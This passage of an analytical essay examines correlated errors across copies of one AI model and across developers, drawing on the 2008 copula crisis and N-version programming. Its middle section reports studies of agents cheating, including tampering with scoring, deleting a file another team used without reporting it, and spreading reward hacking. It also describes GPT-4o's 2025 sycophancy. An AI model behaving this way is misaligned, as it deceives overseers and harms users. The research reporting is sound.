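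The finding doesn't show that the error for mortgages was the same size, or that such an error is enough to cause a disaster. The banks' derivatives departments used Gaussian copulas mainly to price CDOs based on corporate debt, and MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, found that the losses in this business were very large but survivable. An individual bank might lose a billion dollars, while the losses of $20 billion to $50 billion that could destroy a global bank came from elsewhere. They attribute the copula's contribution to the crisis mainly to the rating agencies' use of it to rate CDOs made from mortgage securities. Standard & Poor's, for example, began in 2001 by assuming a correlation of 0.3 between securities of the same type.

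The people who built and used copula models at banks and hedge funds already knew the models were flawed. MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight modellers before the crisis. Five gave an opinion of the copula, and four of them were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth defended it as flexible and fast but admitted it tends to underestimate extreme events. Witt distrusted it for the same reason and developed an alternative for Moody's, but his superiors chose the copula.

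Modellers kept using the copula because everyone else did. A trader could count the expected profit from a ten-year deal immediately, and earn a bonus on it, only if accountants and risk controllers accepted the valuation. They compared it with valuations at other banks, almost all of which used the copula. A modeller with a better method would also have had to hedge (buy offsetting investments) in a market that priced everything with the copula, and might have lost money for years before prices proved the method right. One modeller said in January 2007 that a model's most important role was as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss). The quotation weakens the popular explanation that bankers trusted a formula they didn't understand.

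### Leverage and forced sales

Losses on mortgage securities were less than $350 billion, or under 2.5% of a year's US economic output. Ospina and Uhlig remark that a worldwide recession would be hard to explain by losses of that size. Much of the explanation is who bore the losses and how much those firms had borrowed.

A fund that owns $20 of securities for every dollar of its own money is ruined if their price falls by 5%, even if every borrower eventually pays in full. Its lenders may demand their money back before then, forcing it to sell. If many funds sell the same securities at once, the price falls further and more funds get into trouble. A common factor can start this process (systematic risk), but the forced sales then pass losses from one firm to another (systemic risk).

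The mortgage business involved borrowing at every stage. Homeowners made small down payments, issuers financed mortgage securities and CDOs with debt, and many of the funds that bought them had also borrowed heavily. *The CDO Machine* reports that some of the highest leverage was at Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the insurer AIG. They had kept or bought the supposedly safest tranches and set aside little or no capital against them. The losses were concentrated in firms that, like these, had trusted their own models.

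Ratings had attracted buyers to mortgage securities and CDOs, and mass downgrades, which began in July 2007, helped to drive them out. Insurance Journal (2011) quotes the staff of a US Senate investigation, who called the downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis". *The Credit Rating Crisis*, an article from the National Bureau of Economic Research, says that downgrades of these CDOs led to large selloffs. Financial institutions had written down more than $500 billion by early 2009, including over $200 billion from severely downgraded CDOs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission identified the earlier collapse in housing as the spark. These accounts are compatible, because the fall in house prices caused the defaults, and the downgrades gave thousands of investors the same reason to sell.

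Market prices also fell further than the later losses on mortgages justified. Ospina and Uhlig cite a 2011 study by Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace of an index that tracked the cost of insuring AAA subprime securities. The study found that the index's prices during the crisis were inconsistent with any reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults. Investors who could hold such securities to maturity usually got nearly all their money back, but those who had borrowed to buy them might have had to sell when prices were lowest.

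### The lesson that survives

The evidence suggests that underestimated correlation was one of several causes of the 2008 crisis. Assumed default rates were also too low, agencies gave better ratings than their models supported, and leverage made the losses far more destructive. But correlation is essential to explaining why CDOs lost 65% of their value when the AAA securities one layer below lost 2.3%. The CDOs' safety depended on BBB securities not failing together, and the agencies had estimated the risk of joint failure from years when house prices were rising.

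The last step of the four-step argument is therefore too broad for the comparison with AI fleets. Mortgage pools in general are a poor example because most AAA securities made directly from them had enough protection to survive a national fall in house prices. A better parallel is a safeguard that works only if several failures do not happen together, such as a second AI model that checks the first. Before relying on such a safeguard, a deployer would need evidence from conditions in which the common factor had changed.

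## Errors shared by copies of one model

Copies of an AI model run on the same learned parameters, so if training left the model with a factual error or a bad habit, every copy has it. Copies deployed by the same company usually also share a system prompt, the standing instructions that the company writes and each copy receives before the user's message. When the developer releases a new version of the parameters, most copies usually change within days of one another.

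Each copy handles its own cases, with its own documents, search results and earlier messages. Copies also differ by chance, because most systems pick each word at random using probabilities the model assigns. Small inconsistencies in how computers carry out the calculation, which operators generally can't switch off, are another source of variation (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*).

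Copies of one model tend to differ more in details than in overall approach. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes two runs of one agent on the same task that used the same tools in the same order but entered different details. For example, two copies asked to arrange a meeting with an email's sender might both find the email, look up the sender and open the calendar, but propose different times. Both copies fail if the plan they share is wrong, but perhaps only one fails if the mistake is in a detail. The correlation between their errors is therefore high but below 1.

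### The same question or different ones

Suppose a model tends to overestimate the number of piano tuners in a city by a factor of ten. Two copies asked for that number will both give estimates about ten times too high. Their errors are unlikely to match if one copy estimates piano tuners and the other estimates rainfall.

Fortuna and Bertalanič used Fermi questions to measure how far copies of one model share errors. For a typical model, the errors in two answers to the same question had a correlation of about 0.91. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error of a single answer by only 1.7%, whereas it would have reduced it by at least 74% if the answers had shared no error on each question. Because some runs of the experiment used different prompts, the researchers then subtracted the average error on each question within each run. The remaining errors of two copies from the same team had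 a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03, depending on the model, so within a run the copies shared an error on each question but otherwise varied as if they were independent.

A benchmark correlation therefore doesn't apply directly to a fleet whose copies handle different cases. Suppose that each day brings 70 new kinds of case, that each copy gets one kind at random, and that errors on different kinds are unrelated. Two copies get the same kind 1 time in 70, so if the correlation within a kind is 0.7, the correlation across the fleet is 0.7 divided by 70, or 0.01. The benchmark correlation is a better guide to the fleet's worst days than to its ordinary ones, because on the worst days every copy gets the same new kind of case. The correlation across the fleet is then 0.7, and the effective number falls from about 100 to less than 1.5.

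### Ten copies in a prediction market

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a particular answer is right. The price combines their judgments, and if their errors are independent, many cancel out. Begin and colleagues tested whether this works when the traders are copies of one model.

The experiment used ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and each offered one right and one wrong answer. The copies traded in random order for three rounds per question. Each copy could see the current price and bought shares in an answer only if its stated confidence in that answer was higher than the price. Each started with $100 and kept its winnings over 50 questions, so copies that had done well could bet more.

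The ten copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so together the copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The gap is within the margin of error, so the market wasn't clearly worse than one copy, but there was no evidence it was better. A simple majority of ten independent traders, each right 70% of the time, would have been right about 90% of the time.

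Adding copies beyond five didn't help, because the effective number at five was already close to the ceiling. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right 67.6%, 68.0%, 66.0% and 69.6% of the time. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) likewise found that performance levels off as identical agents join a team, because their outputs increasingly overlap.

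Copies of the same model were also correlated when Begin and colleagues ran four small models outside the market, where the copies couldn't follow earlier trades by watching the price. Their average correlation was 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral, so most of the correlation doesn't depend on the copies seeing one another's bets. The average between different models was 0.40, so having the same model added about 0.28.

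Instructions also affected the correlation between copies. Copies told to work out the truth and bet against it had a correlation of only 0.34. When the researchers gave ten honest copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with the roles and 70.4% without them, but the margins of error overlap.

Discussion between copies had mixed results. When nine honest copies and one saboteur debated the answers, they were right 74.0% of the time, better than the market. With nine saboteurs and one honest copy, they were right only 44.0% of the time, against 59.6% for the market. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that three rounds of debate reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but barely changed the error shared on each question. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much as those that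 debated.

### Randomness in the answers

If copies agree too much, an obvious remedy is to make their answers more random. Temperature is the setting that controls this. At low temperatures a model almost always picks the most probable next word, and at higher ones it picks less probable words more often. Begin and colleagues tested Llama at four temperatures:

| Temperature | Correlation between copies | Effective number of ten copies | Accuracy |
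|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 71.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 69.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 69.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 3.4 | 61.9% |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation considerably and reduced accuracy only slightly. Above 1.0, the copies became more independent mainly by making more mistakes. Giving the copies in one market a range of temperatures lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.45, but also lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 66.0%.

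Even the improvement up to a temperature of 1.0 may be smaller than it seems. Suppose a copy gets a question wrong nine times out of ten at a low temperature and six times out of ten at a higher one. At the higher temperature the copies disagree more, so their measured correlation falls, but a majority vote of a large group will still be wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results fit this explanation. When they raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0, the typical spread of answers within a team more than quadrupled, but the error of a team of ten changed by at most about 1%.

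### What preference training does

Developers train a language model in stages. It first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, the developer uses pairs of answers in which people or another model have marked one as better, and adjusts the parameters to make the better kind more probable. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after this last stage, using versions that two research groups had released:

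| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Preference training raised the correlation by 0.24 in the smaller Tulu model and by 0.28 in the larger one. The rise of 0.46 in the Princeton model is weaker evidence because that model was barely more accurate than random guessing before preference training. Random guesses are uncorrelated, so part of the rise may only mean that the model's answers became less random. A further training stage, which rewards answers that a computer can check, added 0.03 to the smaller Tulu model's correlation, too little to distinguish from chance.

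The researchers' explanation is that preference training concentrates probability on a favoured answer, so random draws that used to produce different answers now produce the same one. This isn't harmful when the favoured answer is right. By the formula for two failures at once, the share of questions that two copies of the larger Tulu model would both get wrong falls from about 20% before preference training to 18% after it, because accuracy rose by ten points. For the smaller model, the share rises from 25% to 29%.

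All these results come from open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, far behind the leading models of 2026. The questions had only two possible answers, so two copies that were both wrong always gave the same wrong answer. TruthfulQA's questions are also about misconceptions that models probably absorbed from human writing, so shared errors may be more common than on other tasks. The researchers tested only one method of preference training, direct preference optimization.

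### Larger and newer models

Tests of larger models also find high correlations. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran some of the leading models of October 2025 on two benchmarks, FRAMES and GAIA, whose questions require research and several steps of reasoning. Most models answered each question 64 times. The researchers calculated the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that came from differences between questions, which gives the correlation between two runs on the same question.

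For GPT-5 with web search, this correlation was 0.50 on FRAMES and between 0.63 and 0.77 on the three difficulty levels of GAIA. It was 0.69 on FRAMES and 0.76 on a sample of GAIA questions for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 0.71 and 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was wrong 23% of the time overall on FRAMES, but a correlation of 0.50 means that when one run was wrong, a second was wrong about 61% of the time.

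Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign of reliability, because it means that an agent will perform the same way tomorrow. But it also means that a second copy is less likely to catch the first one's mistakes. Some of the correlation reflects hard questions, which unrelated models and people would often get wrong too. The FRAMES results also rest on only 50 questions. The correlation did not change consistently with capability, since GPT-5's was higher than the older GPT-4o's on every level of GAIA but lower on FRAMES.

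Forecasting studies likewise find that extra copies add little. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) averaged ten GPT-5.1 forecasts for each question, which cut the Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened) by 6.6%. If the runs differ only by independent noise, averaging ten removes nine-tenths of it, so even a thousand runs could not have cut the score by much more than 7%. Much of the remaining score may come from uncertainty about the future that no forecaster could remove. Averaging reduced contradictions between forecasts much more. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and the squared departure from this rule fell by 76%.

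Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best team of five forecasts from a pool of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best team included no more than two forecasts from any one model. The rules allowed at most three forecasts from each model, so no team could have relied on a single model, although the researchers emphasize that the best team never did. The study used only 113 questions and gave no confidence intervals.

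Agreement between copies of a model can make prices more accurate when the information they share is right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes simulated markets in which copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash) traded alongside random traders. When the copies received an accurate estimate of an asset's value, prices moved closer to that value as the copies' share of the market grew. The researchers then gave every copy commentary claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of copies, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment mainly shows what happens when every copy relies on the same bad source.

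### From one model's tendency to a fleet's error rate

Copies also share an average error rate, which can differ greatly between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

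Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, repeating each variant of a scenario five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If 10,000 copies of each model did one such task a day, the GPT-6.2 Astra copies would cheat about 80 times a day and the Gemini 3.8 Flash copies about 6,280 times. Everyday work probably offers fewer chances to cheat than the test scenarios, so the ratio between the models may be more informative than the totals.

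A company with 10,000 employees probably has a rate of misconduct close to the average for similar workers, because some cut corners and many don't. If it uses 10,000 copies of one model instead, it gets that model's rate. The rate behaves like a constant bias while the company keeps the model. Changing the model changes the rate in every copy at once, so over several versions the rate acts as a common factor. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a company that switched to it from Gemini 3.8 Flash could expect far less cheating across all its copies.

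Models with the same average cheating rate can differ in how their cheating clusters. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 4%, as would one that cheated at random in 4% of runs in every scenario. Every copy of the first model that encountered that one scenario would cheat.

Copies that work together can also pick up cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to imitate. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A fleet can suffer both from this spread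 between agents and from the separate effect of a common factor.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

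OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The copies shared parameters and instructions, which had spread the fault but also let OpenAI correct it centrally.

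The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately and found beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. Comparing copies of the model with one another would not have exposed the problem, because they had all changed in the same way. A larger user trial could well have produced the same approval, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same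 kind of feedback that had helped to make the model sycophantic.

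## Errors shared by models from different developers

A company that used GPT-4o alongside another developer's model in April 2025 would still have had one model unaffected by the sycophantic update. Buying from several developers protects against faults that only one of them introduces, but much less against mistakes that all the models make. Separately built models share many such mistakes.

### Programs written by separate teams

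Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without communicating, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If the versions failed independently, a few fairly reliable programs could form an extremely reliable system. By the 1980s, engineers were running pairs of separately written programs in aircraft controls and railway signals.

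In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and in two cases eight programs failed.

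About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, some students tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the joint failures partly to ambiguous specifications. Knight and Leveson thought the students had misunderstood geometry or computer arithmetic in the same ways, and that none of the shared faults came from the specification.

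Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) (the Greek letter theta) be the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on input x, so that harder inputs have a higher θ. Now pick two programmers at random and give both their programs the input x. The programmers worked separately, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, one program fails with probability p, the mean of θ, and both fail with probability

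mean of θ² = p² + variance of θ.

This is the definition of variance, rearranged. Independence would give p² alone, so the extra joint failures equal the variance of difficulty, and they disappear only if every input is equally hard. Dividing the extra part by p(1 − p) gives the correlation:

ρ = variance of θ / (p(1 − p)).

If programs fail 40% of the time on half the inputs and 60% of the time on the other half, two programs fail together 26% of the time, compared with 25% if their failures were independent, and ρ is 0.04. The same formula gives the factory town's correlation of 0.25, with good and bad years in place of easy and hard inputs.

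A few very hard inputs can make a majority vote much less reliable than it would be if programs failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, an average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail. A majority vote needs seventeen programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas an engineer who assumed independence would expect to need five. On any input that more than half of programmers get wrong, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

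Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models in five agent systems, each writing in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed in a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to confuse the smallest circle that encloses three points with the circle that passes through all three.

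Majority voting among three programs still helped, reducing the average failure rate from 387 cases in a million for a single program to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. The worst trios failed on 419 cases in a million, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

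### The same wrong answers

Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Two of their three datasets came from public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice tests:

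| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated a quarter of the pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

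More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 percentage points more often when both were wrong. Having the same developer added only 2 points to this agreement rate on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face.

The chance figures assume that a model that errs picks at random among the wrong options. This understates chance agreement, because test writers include wrong options that look right. If models that err choose one wrong option 80% of the time and two others 10% of the time each, two independent models will agree on 66% of the questions they both get wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore calculated chance agreement from the wrong answers that other models gave to the same questions. Their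 baseline corrects for tempting options, but it also hides any misconception that all the models share.

Agreement on wrong answers matters most when people combine models' answers by majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

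Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models, the resulting scores overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. The scores understated the accuracy of stronger models, which got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong. Some judges especially overstated the accuracy of models from their own company.

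### A simulated job market

Shared errors could also shut the same people out of many jobs. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each use a model to rank applicants and then interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the 20 firms used 20 different models, about 20% got no interview, though some of those applicants may not have suited any of the jobs. If every firm had used the same model for the same job description, the figure would have been 75%. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview, even though the models' errors were correlated.

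In another simulation, each firm could hire one person. Firms did worst when they all used the same model, because the best applicants were less likely to find a job. They did best when each used one of the latest models from five companies. The errors of those models were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but the models were also more accurate.

Applicants who found jobs did better when all firms used one model, because the same people got many offers and could choose the employer they preferred. A single model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely if firms ranked people at random.

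### Errors in forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already public. A model's error was its stated probability minus the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but the average correlation was almost the same, 0.78, after excluding the questions where this was most likely.

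This figure overstates how much the models' judgments have in common, because their errors are measured against the same outcomes, which push them in the same direction. If two forecasters picked probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the questions turned out yes, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. That comparison is fair only if the earlier research calculated errors on yes-or-no outcomes in the same way. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared fault.

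Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards those of the models. They also moved towards the truth, and after adjusting for this, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models (p = 0.36). But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it is weak evidence that people were unaffected. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. Their combined forecasts had about half the squared error of the best model's, so they had little reason to copy it.

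### What the measures can and cannot show

Two models that each get 10 questions out of 100 wrong might miss the same ten but give different wrong answers. Their right-or-wrong records then have a correlation of 1, but they never agree when both are wrong. Or they might both miss only one question, as independence predicts, and give the same wrong answer to it. The correlation is then 0, and they agree on 100% of their joint errors. The best measure depends on how a deployer combines the models:

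| Measure | Useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | Votes, where matching wrong answers can win | How often both are wrong |
| Correlation of right-or-wrong records | Backups and reviewers, where harm requires two failures | Whether the wrong answers match |
| Correlation of signed errors | Averages of numerical estimates, where opposite errors cancel | Constant bias, and how much of the shared error comes from an unpredictable outcome |

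When two models differ in accuracy, the correlation between their right-or-wrong records has a maximum below 1. If one model errs 10% of the time and the other 5%, the correlation can't exceed 0.69, even if the second errs only when the first does. A correlation between the models' answers also counts agreement on right answers, so accurate models can score high without sharing errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* reports a correlation of 0.52 between the answers of five models, which doesn't show how far their errors coincide.

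None of these pairwise measures shows how often a whole group of models fails at once. Chen gave 330 hard mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to the models' pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%, so it underestimated the tail here too, although the true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems.

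Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that would affect every model in ordinary use, because when dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one is likely to guess correctly. In a set of multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When he removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, he found ten that every model got wrong.

Measuring errors usually requires an answer key, which deployers often lack. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a way to detect some shared errors without one. They gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as a claim that 61 is less than 72 and a claim that it is greater. If two models each accept both statements, they have both made an error, whichever statement is true. But the method can't detect an error if both models accept the false statement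 and reject the true one, because their answers then contain no contradiction.

### How much a second developer helps

The models tested by Kim and colleagues and by Spiro are old by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones still share errors. Chen tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on two sets of questions. The average error correlations between models from different developers were 0.46 and 0.38, only slightly below the 0.53 and 0.40 between different models from the same developer.

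Using different models makes a bigger difference when the alternative is asking one model repeatedly. Three studies measured the correlation for both approaches, and the table shows the maximum effective number that each correlation implies.

| Study | Correlation, same model | Correlation, different models | Ceiling, same model | Ceiling, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues, common misconceptions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
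| Fortuna and Bertalanič, numerical estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Chen, models of similar accuracy | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Using different models raises the ceiling by half or more, but it stays below three. The gain in accuracy depends on choosing models of similar quality. In Chen's experiment, three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. But when he formed every possible trio from the 15 models, a majority vote was on average 2 points less accurate than the trio's best member on the easier questions and 10 points less accurate on the harder ones.

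Lower error correlation doesn't always reduce joint errors by much. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models from five families, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the joint-failure formula, about half of these joint errors came from the product of the two models' error rates, which a lower correlation doesn't change. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a deployer would learn more by testing particular pairs than by checking who made them.

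Tieman and Markou tried to find models that differ in how they produce answers. They collected responses to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together, since similar texts compress better as a pair. They then had groups of five dissimilar models vote on answers to unrelated tests. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 10% fewer than the 12.7 for groups of similar accuracy.

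### Possible causes

Spiro suggests that models from rival companies make similar mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same public internet, use human feedback that may teach similar habits, and build them on the same basic design, the transformer. Tieman and Markou add distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's outputs. The new model can then inherit the other's mistakes even if there is no public link between the two. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between them.

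The evidence doesn't separate these causes, but it suggests that the developer's identity explains little. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures still gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both got wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs. Randomness in training doesn't add much variety either. Hossain and colleagues compared two judges trained in the same way from one base model but with different random seeds. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with 0.24 between different models. A cleaner test would be to train otherwise identical models on separate data, but this would be very expensive at the scale of the leading models.

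Models' errors can become more correlated as the models improve. Suppose that every model gets the same 10 questions out of 100 wrong, and that each model independently gets 20% of the others wrong. The correlation between two models' errors is then 0.29. If better training cuts the 20% to 2% but leaves the ten shared errors, the correlation rises to 0.83, even though the share of questions that both models get wrong falls from 13.6% to 10.0%. Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models, and a similar finding by Goel and colleagues, could partly reflect this process. Knight and Leveson suspected a similar process in software, where testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which testing makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

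### Shared difficulty and shared defects

Eckhardt and Lee's result supports an objection to all these measurements. If some questions are hard, models will fail on them together even without a common flaw, and so will people. The cause doesn't matter to a deployer who needs to know how often two models fail together, since the harm is the same. But a firm deciding whether to replace people with models needs to know whether the models share more errors than the people did.

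Difficulty also depends on who is answering. In the derivation, θ(x) describes one population, and programmers and language models are different populations. If most people get a question right and nearly every model gets it wrong, the models share a defect, even though the question is hard for them. The right baseline is therefore the correlation between people's errors on the same task, calculated the same way.

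The missile experiments come closest to providing one. The students' programs failed together ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and the AI agents' programs 3.7 times as often. One very poor AI program lowered the agents' ratio by raising the expected number of coincidences, so the lower ratio may not favour the agents. Among programs in the same language, the agents' ratio was at least 17.

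In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same cases, a correlation of 1. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that no two programs from different universities had a correlation above about 0.6. The agents wrote flawless programs more often than the students did, but their faulty programs were more alike. These results cover only one task, and most of the AI programs' failures came from the same few mistakes.

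Mistakes in the answer key could also make models appear to share errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled. Removing those questions changed the average error on each question by only about 5%, so a faulty key wasn't the main source of the shared error.

All nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 sentence pairs. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one pair. How difficult the pairs were for people explained little of the correlation. In about half of the mistakes on those 51 pairs, a judge saw a contradiction where most people did not. A human reviewer could probably catch some of these errors, even if they were no more accurate overall than the models.

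## Why tests in ordinary conditions miss the shared risk

To measure how often models fail together, researchers usually give them a fixed set of questions over a few days or weeks. This can reveal shared errors on hard questions, but not errors that appear only when conditions change, as when a new kind of fraud spreads. Adding questions doesn't solve this, because the models still answer them all under the same conditions. The agencies that rated mortgage CDOs also had data on many loans, but it covered a period of rising house prices.

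### A million test runs

Suppose a firm tests a claims model on a million claims in March and finds 20,000 errors, a rate of 2%. The usual standard error of a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of claims tested, which gives 0.014 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 1.97% to 2.03%.

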